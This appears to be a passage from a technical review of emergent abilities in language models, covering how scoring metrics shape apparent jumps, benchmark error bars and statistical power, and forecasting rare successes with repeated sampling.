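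The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If nine-tenths of all the curves used them, they would account for about nine-tenths of the jumps even if the metric made no difference. Many of the other metrics are specialised, including several that measure gender bias, and probably gave few chances to observe a new ability. The finding fits the metric explanation, but rescoring the same outputs is stronger evidence.

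Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed near zero before rising sharply.

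Schaeffer and colleagues found similar results in image classification. Transformers that recognised handwritten characters and convolutional networks that recognised handwritten digits improved smoothly when scored on one image at a time. A jump appeared when the networks got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. For example, a network that classifies about 90% of single images correctly gets all ten images in a group right only about 35% of the time.

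These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump. To find out how many of the jumps in language models have this cause, researchers have to examine those models' own outputs.

### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Multiple-choice accuracy can also jump, even though it doesn't require a long run of correct tokens. An answer counts as correct only when the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If the model reaches that threshold on many questions at about the same scale, average accuracy rises suddenly, even though the probabilities change gradually. The Brier score has no such threshold, and when Schaeffer and colleagues used it to score the LaMDA family on BIG-Bench tasks where multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

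Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a model's Brier score can improve even if the model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities help to identify the right answer, but the second model's score is half the first's because it never puts a high probability on a wrong answer.

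On this view, a model improves on guessing only when its Brier score is lower than the score from giving every option equal probability. Du and colleagues applied this standard to the four LaMDA tasks, which have two, two, four and five options. They inferred that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, which puts the guessing baselines at 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model beat the baseline.

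Overconfidence can also push a knowledgeable model's Brier score above the baseline. A model that is always completely certain, and right 40% of the time on four-option questions, scores 1.2. But its accuracy would be well above chance, whereas the smaller LaMDA models were near chance. Those models may only have become less confident in their guesses, so the smooth Brier curves don't show that they were gradually acquiring the ability.

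### From log-probability to accuracy

A later paper by an overlapping team, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), examined why multiple-choice scores are so much harder to predict than loss. The team followed the calculation from the log-probability of the correct answer to the final accuracy and measured how each step affected the score's relationship with compute.

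The tester starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option out of everything it could have written, and takes the exponential to get an ordinary probability. The tester then keeps only the available options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so the correct option's share also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The tester calculates both accuracy and the Brier score from these shares.

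An invented example shows how a model can improve at the start of this calculation and get worse at the end.

| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Probability of correct option | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of strongest wrong option | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Probability of each other wrong option | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
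| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

Compared with the smaller model, the larger model assigns twice the probability to the correct option but five times the probability to one wrong option. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability could miss the change in accuracy.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used models of different sizes from the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT families, and checkpoints from longer training runs of OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. They tested the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of difficult school science questions called ARC Challenge. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute, then compared the distribution of these correlations across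 metrics.

On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities preserves their order, so it didn't change rank correlations. Rescaling the probabilities over the available options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed the share little, and switching to accuracy reduced it further. For each of three standard measures of correlation, this ordering of metrics held in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics.

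Part of the final drop occurs because scores can only be 0 or 1, which lowers their correlation with compute even when there is no noise. If eight models differ in compute and only the largest answers a question correctly, the rank correlation is only 0.58. This effect can't explain the larger drop at the rescaling step, where the scores are still continuous.

The wrong options cause that drop because their probabilities also change with compute. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tended to rise together, probably because larger models are better at predicting relevant text. But among questions with the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

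Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts in probability don't necessarily cancel as ordinary measurement errors tend to. Accuracy depends on whether a wrong option overtakes the correct one, so equal shifts in opposite directions can have very different effects. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, and incorrectly when it all goes to one of them. The average probability on wrong options across the test doesn't show which case applies to each question.

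Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues examined LaMDA on three multiple-choice tasks, one of which had only 32 questions. They found that the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect options moved together among the smaller models and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that BIG-Bench accuracy generally improved because the gap between the perplexities of correct and incorrect options grew, rather than because the model learned to give wrong options a lower probability.

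Du and colleagues conclude that the perplexity of the correct option alone is the wrong metric for multiple choice. That perplexity can improve smoothly while the model still cannot distinguish the correct option from the others. A better measure would compare the options, but any such measure brings back the fluctuations that make accuracy hard to predict.

The 2024 results therefore qualify the advice to use continuous metrics. The Brier score can turn a jump into a smooth average curve, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that it doesn't restore the correlation lost in rescaling. They suggest fitting a separate scaling trend to every wrong option of every question, but say it is unclear whether such trends can be extrapolated accurately. They didn't test forecasts on held-out larger models, and their experiments cover only answers selected by probability, not answers a model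 writes out.

### Exact match as the ability that matters

Some researchers accept that metrics shape the curves but don't think this makes emergence unimportant. In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, the 2022 catalogue's first author, argues that exact match is often what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks partial credit doesn't help in judging whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

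Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height approaches one metre. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether jumps lower than one metre have any value.

In a task that requires a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. With 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. The sharp rise is then a real change in what people can do with the model, even if its reliability on each step improved gradually.

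This argument counters the claim that emergence is only an artefact, even if the underlying change is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies measuring whether people's judgements of model outputs also have thresholds. Partial success has value in some tasks, such as translation, where a text with one wrong word is still useful, but not in others, such as entering a password.

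### Why a smooth substitute is not yet a forecast

A smooth metric found after a jump has been observed may make the jump look gradual, but it doesn't necessarily make it predictable. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the 2023 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li replied that the abilities remain unpredictable in the sense that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

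According to Wei, a successful forecast would involve measuring both the smooth metric and exact match on small models, extrapolating the smooth metric to a larger one, and converting the result into an exact-match score. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. In the 2022 data, LaMDA's loss on six tasks improved even while its scores were near chance, but he and his colleagues hadn't been able to use this to predict where the scores would rise.

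Converting a forecast of token errors into exact-match accuracy can fail even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose researchers correctly forecast that a model will average three wrong tokens per ten-token answer. Exact match could be 70%, if the model gets seven answers in ten completely right and every token wrong in the other three. It could also be zero, if every answer contains exactly three errors. To narrow this range, the researchers need to know how errors cluster and whether the clustering changes with scale.

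Tasks with many steps may have no suitable smooth metric before the jump. Windows on Theory points out that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. Edit distance works for addition because everyone knows the correct digits. For an unsolved research problem, a grader might not recognise a partly correct solution.

Wei also answers the objection that any curve would look continuous if there were enough model sizes. He agrees in theory, but says the flat part of the curve still couldn't be used to predict the rise. He notes that GPT-4's loss on some evaluations could be predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but says other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute.

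### Tasks that stay abrupt under other metrics

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that metric choice accounts for some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples. Alex Tamkin, then a research scientist at Anthropic, similarly said in Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain under continuous metrics and in tasks with only one prediction step, where errors can't compound.

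Wei and colleagues tested whether partial credit would remove the jumps on three BIG-Bench tasks where models write out their answers. They used every metric the benchmark provided for those tasks, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with reference answers, and BLEURT, which uses a trained model to compare texts. Performance still rose sharply under every metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit doesn't make a metric linear. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the overlap in single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences, so a zero at any length makes the whole score zero. The three-word answer "hello there general" scores zero even when it matches the reference perfectly, because it contains no four-word sequence. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% made ROUGE fall sharply. This weakens the evidence from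 BLEU and ROUGE but doesn't cover BLEURT.

Loss is a more direct test because it has no threshold and doesn't require the whole answer to be right. In the three writing tasks for which Wei and colleagues plotted LaMDA's loss, it fell slowly among the smaller models, then faster from about the size where the ordinary score began to rise sharply. Wei singles out transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where a large kink breaks the trend. A power law always flattens when plotted against the logarithm of size, so a loss that falls slowly and then faster doesn't fit one. Such tasks therefore violate the first assumption in the derivation of exact match, that loss follows a power law, regardless of the metric used to score them.

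Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on two exams with four-option questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Accuracy stayed near 25% until pretraining loss fell to a certain level, then began to rise. The probability assigned to the correct answer began to rise at the same point. The Brier score started improving earlier, but was no better than the guessing baseline of 0.75 until that point. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error at chance is only about 0.4 points, and the test's size can't explain why accuracy stayed flat.

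The turn may reflect a change in how models answer exams more than a sudden gain in knowledge. Zhao and colleagues note that performance on MMLU jumps after a model learns the multiple-choice format. If so, the transition is real and still appears under a different metric, but it should not be called the emergence of knowledge about law or medicine. They also found that training runs with different seeds can form separate clusters even under a continuous loss metric.

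A continuous metric can also hide change if it averages over questions that behave differently. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in six tasks by difficulty and scores each group with a variant of the Brier score. On the hardest questions, performance gets worse as models grow and then improves. On the easiest, it improves, declines and then improves steadily. Before the scale at which performance jumps, these opposite trends can cancel out, leaving the average nearly flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends examining questions of different difficulty separately before claiming emergence. However, the 2024 study sorts questions using the scores of models below the emergence threshold, so researchers need to know where the jump is before they can apply this method.

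## How many test questions does it take to rule a weak ability out?

A model that fails every question on a test may still have a success rate above zero. The test only puts an upper limit on that rate, and the limit depends on the number of questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave small GPT-3 models more arithmetic problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Before calling an ability absent, a researcher therefore has to work out how high a success rate the test could have missed.

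### A score as an estimate

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The observed score s̄ is an estimate of the model's average score on the whole pool. With n independent right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), as before, and the 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 standard errors.

HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164 questions. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

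### What a score of zero permits

The formula fails when scores are near zero, which is where it matters most for claims of emergence. If a model gets every question wrong, s̄ is 0 and so is the standard error, as if the test had proved that the model can't do the task at all. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises the method for this reason. In the paper's simulations of 100-question tests, the method's 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which still have a sensible width when the score is zero.

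The upper limit for a zero score is easy to derive. A model with success rate p gets n independent questions wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero correct out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The two-sided Wilson interval extends to 3.7%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, where ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 harmless responses in a row.

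A test of n questions cannot reliably detect a success rate of 1/n, because a model with that true rate will score zero more than a third of the time. The rate has to be about 3/n for the test to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success.

A model can have considerable skill and still score zero on a harsh metric, so an ability reported as "absent" may only be too weak for the test to detect. In the earlier ten-token example, the model that got 70% of its tokens right had an exact-match rate of 2.8%, so it would score zero on about one in 17 tests of 100 questions each.

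### The cost of guessing

Multiple choice makes weak abilities much harder to detect, because lucky guesses add noise. The relevant calculation is a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models, and its counterpart for comparing one model with a known chance level is:

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × c(1 − c)/δ²

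Here c is the chance level and δ is the gain to detect. The term z_(α/2) is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. With four answer options and a gain of one percentage point, n = 7.85 × 0.1875/0.0001, or about 14,700 questions.

A model that knows 1.3% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 26%, which gives the one-point gain in this example. If the same questions had no options and could not be answered by guessing, about 225 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. The table compares the two formats for several test sizes. The multiple-choice figures for the smallest tests are rough because they rely on a normal approximation.

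| Questions | Highest success rate compatible with zero correct | Smallest gain over 25% chance detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% | 21 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12 points |
| 164 | 1.8% | 9.5 points |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 2.7 points |
| 14,042 | 0.02% | 1.0 point |

The last row has as many questions as MMLU, and the first has as many as one of the multiple-choice tasks on which Wei and colleagues examined LaMDA. On a four-option test that short, a model would need a true accuracy of about 46% to be reliably distinguishable from one that guesses.

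### Questions that share a source

These calculations assume independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or generate variants of one template. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get all its questions wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

Clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the error grows. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. That makes DROP about as precise as a test of 1,030 independent questions. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250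 math problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Survey statisticians summarise the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which multiplies the variance. In this formula, m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers. When a small model was tested on 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

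Clustering can both hide an ability and exaggerate a jump. If variants of a template always succeed or fail together, 100 wrong answers from ten templates provide no more information than ten wrong answers, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. A slightly larger model that learns to solve one template would then gain ten points at once. The clustered formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it also returns zero when every answer is wrong. Even with some correct answers, ten templates are too few for a reliable estimate. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole templates, they contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%.

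### Comparing neighbouring model sizes

Both of the scores that make up a jump have sampling error. If the two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison removes the part of the error that comes from some questions being harder than others. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If the models have equal standard errors and r is 0.5, the difference between their scores has the same standard error as either score alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found this to be a good rule of thumb on most benchmarks. Two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant, or about 8 points if their scores are paired by question.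 Pairing the scores and also averaging many answers to each question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Pairing helps least just before a jump in performance, where the smaller model may get every question wrong. Its scores then don't vary, so they can't correlate with the larger model's. A simple alternative is the sign test, which ignores questions on which the models agree and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each remaining question were equally likely to favor either model. If the smaller model scores zero and the larger one gets five questions right, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. With six correct answers, it is 0.031. On a 100-question test, a rise from 0 to 6 correct answers is therefore significant at the 5% level, but a rise from 0 to 5 is not.

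Small tests also distort the jumps they detect. If the true rise is from 0 to 3%, a 100-question test will show six or more correct answers only about 8% of the time, and when it does, the measured rise will be at least double the real one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language research and warned that significant improvements from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong. A list of striking jumps taken from short tests would have the same bias.

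### Searching hundreds of tasks

Testing 200 tasks with no real jumps at the 5% level should produce about ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.00025 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. At that level, a larger model would need 13 correct answers instead of six to differ significantly from a smaller model with none, and the four-option test that needed 14,700 questions would need about 38,000.

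The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a survey in which a few errors are acceptable. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/m. All results up to that rank count as discoveries. If the comparisons are independent, false alarms should on average make up no more than 5% of the discoveries. With 20 discoveries among 200 tasks, the cutoff would be 0.005, which is 20 times Bonferroni's.

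Both corrections have to count everything the researcher searched, including alternative metrics, model families and pairs of sizes. A cleaner method is to look for jumps using half of each task's questions, then test any that appear using the other half. This removes jumps caused by a lucky draw of questions, but not those caused by a lucky training run, which would affect both halves.

### Signal and noise during training

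More questions help only if sampling error is the main problem. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied another source of error, the movement of a model's score between neighbouring checkpoints late in training. They defined two quantities for each benchmark:

Signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score, across models trained with similar compute

Noise = standard deviation/mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one training run

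Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models and late checkpoints on 30 benchmarks and studied two kinds of prediction. The first was whether comparing 25 training datasets using small models put them in the same order as comparing them using models with about 1 billion parameters. The share of dataset pairs in the same order, which they call decision accuracy, had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The second was using scaling laws to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, where the error had a correlation of 0.65 with that model's noise. They chose their formula for signal from more than 20 candidates because it correlated most strongly with decision accuracy, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat inflated, though the next best formulas did almost as well.

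Three changes made small-scale results more predictive:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keep only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios | Decision accuracy rises by 2.6 points |
| Average the scores of the last few checkpoints | Decision accuracy on the 30-task average rises from 68.9% to 71.3% |
| Replace accuracy with bits per byte | Decision accuracy rises on 90% of benchmarks, and scaling-law error falls on 73% |

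Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Using it made the largest difference on tasks that small models could barely do. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same metric for small and large models, so the gain shows that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It doesn't show whether bits per byte predicts when the larger models will start writing working programs.

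They also found that on some benchmarks, adding questions beyond about 1,000 brought diminishing returns. A 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a school science test, had less checkpoint noise than a machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions.

Sampling error still matters. Sida Wang points out that successive checkpoints are tested on the same questions, so their scores can be steady even if a different set of questions would have given a different result. Conversely, Heineman and colleagues note that a benchmark can have little sampling error and still fluctuate a lot between checkpoints. A scaling study needs to measure both sampling error and the variation between checkpoints.

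### Choosing the test size in advance

To choose the number of questions, researchers first decide on the smallest improvement that would matter. Suppose they are testing 20 tasks with free-form answers and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% between neighbouring model sizes. Pairing would help little at such low scores, so they can add the two variances, 0.0099 and 0.0291, and use the sum in place of c(1 − c) in the power formula. With δ = 0.02, this gives about 770 questions per task. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tasks raises the number to about 1,460. If the questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and each task needs about 2,600. Correcting for every pair of neighbouring sizes would raise the number further.

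Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a worked example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. It also assumes that the tester can read each model's exact probability of success on every question. With only one right-or-wrong answer per question and scores near 50%, Wang's rule of thumb implies about 2,200 questions.

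Researchers have to estimate the correlation within groups from earlier data. Qiu found that public results from ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, were enough to predict how much less precise a typical new system's score would be if its tasks came from fewer code repositories. The predictions were within 3% for tests that used two or more repositories, and results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well.

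Researchers also need to check that the test works across the whole range of scale. On a 500-question mathematics test, Heineman and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.9 for models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 for models of 7 billion. On SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the ratio fell from 8.7 at about 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, judged that 29 of 60 benchmarks could no longer separate the leading models well. A study may therefore need a fixed test with both easier and harder questions, or an adaptive test that matches questions to each model.

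A pilot run can show whether a longer test is worth the cost. If the scores of late checkpoints vary by three points and the standard error is one point, doubling the number of questions will barely improve the comparison between model sizes. The money would be better spent on averaging checkpoints or more training runs.

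## Can repeated sampling reveal progress hidden near zero?

A weak ability can be detected by adding questions or by asking the same questions many times. A model that samples its answers at random may solve a problem only once in 10,000 tries, so a test that takes one answer per question will almost always record a failure. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PassUntil, an evaluation method that uses repeated sampling to measure such rare successes. They wanted to know whether small models improve steadily while their ordinary scores stay near zero, and whether the improvement is regular enough to forecast.

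### Sampling until an answer passes

PassUntil works through a test one question at a time. The model generates an answer, a program checks it, and the model tries again until r answers have passed. If this takes K answers in total, the estimated success rate on the question is:

PU = r/K

The test score is the average over its questions. Easy questions take a few answers and hard ones take thousands, so most of the sampling goes to questions the model rarely gets right. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped sampling a question after 10,000 answers on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tasks. They call the resolution theoretically infinite because more sampling can always detect a smaller success rate, but in practice the cap limits it. With r = 1 and a cap of 100,000 answers, a question with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 still scores zero 37% of the time.

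Multiplying token probabilities would avoid the need for sampling, but it gives the probability of only one sequence of tokens. Many different programs can solve the same problem, and even a short string can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, "123" can be built from one, two or three of GPT-4's tokens.

In a pilot, Hu and colleagues tested four small public models on two BIG-Bench tasks: naming a film from a row of emojis and answering questions about dates. Both tasks were hard for the models, but with 10,000 attempts per question, they answered most questions correctly at least once.

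### Why r/K is too high on average

The ratio r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the success rate that makes the observed K most probable. Such an estimate can still be wrong on average, and this one is. With r = 1, the first answer passes with probability p, and the estimate is then 1. That case alone contributes p to the average estimate, and every later case adds to it. With natural logarithms, the exact average is:

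Mean of 1/K = p log(1/p)/(1 − p)

| True success rate | Average estimate ÷ true rate, r = 1 | Average estimate ÷ true rate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 2.0 |

When r is at least 2, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased. For r = 2, the probability that the second pass comes on answer K is (K − 1)p²(1 − p)^(K−2). Multiplying this by the estimate, 1/(K − 1), cancels the first factor, and summing over all K gives p² × 1/p = p.

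The inflation comes from the rare runs that succeed early. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the median run needs about 69,000 answers to get one right, so the median estimate is only 1.4 times too high. But in a test of 20 such questions, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes within the first 1,000 answers, which alone raises the test's average estimate to at least five times the true rate.

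Some of the published figures may not have this bias. Hu and colleagues report the success rates of six models on two HumanEval problems, and all of them are exact multiples of 1/1,600. One is 79.7%, which r/K cannot equal when r is 1 or 2. The rates therefore seem to be the share of passes among a fixed 1,600 answers, which is an unbiased estimate.

### The task scaling law and its forecasts

To forecast success rates, Hu and colleagues derived a formula from the scaling law for loss, much like the earlier one for exact match. They gave each token of the answer its own coefficient c_i. They assumed that every token improves with the same exponent α, and that a strong enough model can pass the question, so the loss has no floor. With c as the sum of the c_i, the task scaling law is:

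PU = exp(−cN^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

log(−log PU) = log c − α log N

The left-hand side falls as the model improves. A researcher can therefore plot it against log N for small models and extend the line to forecast its value for a larger one.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. In each series, they used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest model's score in two ways. The simpler method fits one line to the average score on the whole test. The other forecasts each question separately and averages the forecasts, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. For example, between the smallest model and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the success rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%, while on another it rose from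 zero to 0.8%.

Many hard questions had too few passes to fit. For these, Hu and colleagues forecast the 2.4-billion-parameter model's loss on the reference answer, then converted that loss into a success rate using a relationship estimated from easier questions.

| Task and training data | Measured success rate | Error, one line for the test | Error, separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
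| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date questions, code and text | 0.35% | +9% | +1.7% |
| Films from emojis, code and text | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the best of four cases and is partly due to luck, because even with 1,600 answers to each of HumanEval's 164 questions, the measured score would have a standard error of up to 0.8% of its value. On the film task, the more elaborate method did worse than the single line.

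All four forecasts are still reasonably accurate for success rates this low, and an ordinary test of 41 film questions, with one sampled answer per question, would usually have given a score of zero. But the forecasts extrapolated only slightly beyond the fitted models. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used about 2.5 times the compute. In the GPT-3 family that Schaeffer's team tested, the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

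### Slower, steady and accelerating growth

The straight line gives a standard for judging whether an ability improves unusually fast. Hu and colleagues write F(N) for log(−log PU) and sort tasks by the shape of F against log N:

- In scaling-law growth, F is a straight line, so the exponent α is the same at every size.
- In sub-scaling growth, F is convex. It falls ever more slowly, as if α shrank as models grew.
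- In accelerated emergence, F is concave. It falls ever faster, as if α grew.

All three can look like a sudden rise on an ordinary graph of success rate against model size, so they can't be told apart from that graph alone. By this definition, GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition accelerated, because the loss implied by its scores fell slowly at first and then quickly.

A common explanation for jumps is that a task needs several steps in a row. Hu and colleagues prove that this produces the opposite of acceleration if each step follows the task scaling law. The success rates of the steps multiply, so their negative logarithms add:

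−log PU = c₁N^(−α₁) + c₂N^(−α₂) + …

The slope of F at any size is the negative of a weighted average of the exponents, where each step's weight is its share of this sum. As N grows, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest, so the weight shifts to the steps that improve slowly. This lowers the average exponent, which makes F convex. F is straight only when all the exponents are equal.

Acceleration can arise when the model has several ways to solve the whole task. Hu and colleagues suppose that a model contains multiple circuits, which are groups of connected components that each carry out a computation, and that its success rate is that of the best one. The smallest of the negative logarithms then decides the result, and F follows whichever of several straight lines is lowest:

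F(N) = the smallest of (log c_i − α_i log N)

Lines with larger exponents fall faster and eventually drop below the rest. Each change of line makes F steeper, so the curve is concave.

The same two components can slow growth or speed it up, depending on how they combine. Suppose one has a loss of 5N^(−0.25) and the other a loss of 20/N, with N in billions of parameters. If the task needs both, the effective exponent falls from 0.85 at 1 billion parameters to 0.33 at 100 billion. If either is enough, the first is better up to about 6.3 billion parameters and the second is better above that. In this case the success rate at 20 billion is 37%, but a researcher who had measured only models below 6.3 billion would have seen a perfect straight line and forecast 9%, the rate the first component alone would give. Measuring those smaller models with better resolution would not have corrected the forecast.

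### The tasks that accelerated

Hu and colleagues looked for acceleration in eight BIG-Bench tasks that test whether a model can infer an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. They used 20 questions per task, with four solved examples in each prompt. F was concave on five tasks. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models gave no correct answer in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge F's shape.

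A curve that combined two circuits fitted the results better than a straight line, but it has four constants and the line has only two. Hu and colleagues did not use the curve to forecast a larger model's results, and they describe their check of the circuit hypothesis as superficial.

Questions that differ in difficulty can produce the same shape without any change in how the model works. In the following example, every question obeys the task scaling law with α = 0.5, but a tenth are easy (c = 1) and the rest are hard (c = 10).

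| Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average | Fall in F from previous size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 0.005% | 3.7% | – |
| 4 billion | 61% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.20 |
| 16 billion | 78% | 8.2% | 15% | 0.36 |
| 64 billion | 88% | 29% | 35% | 0.58 |
| 256 billion | 94% | 54% | 58% | 0.65 |

For each question, F falls by 0.69 at every step. The average changes much more slowly at first, because the easy questions provide nearly all the early passes and have little room left to improve. It speeds up when the hard questions begin to contribute. By the definition above, this test shows accelerated emergence.

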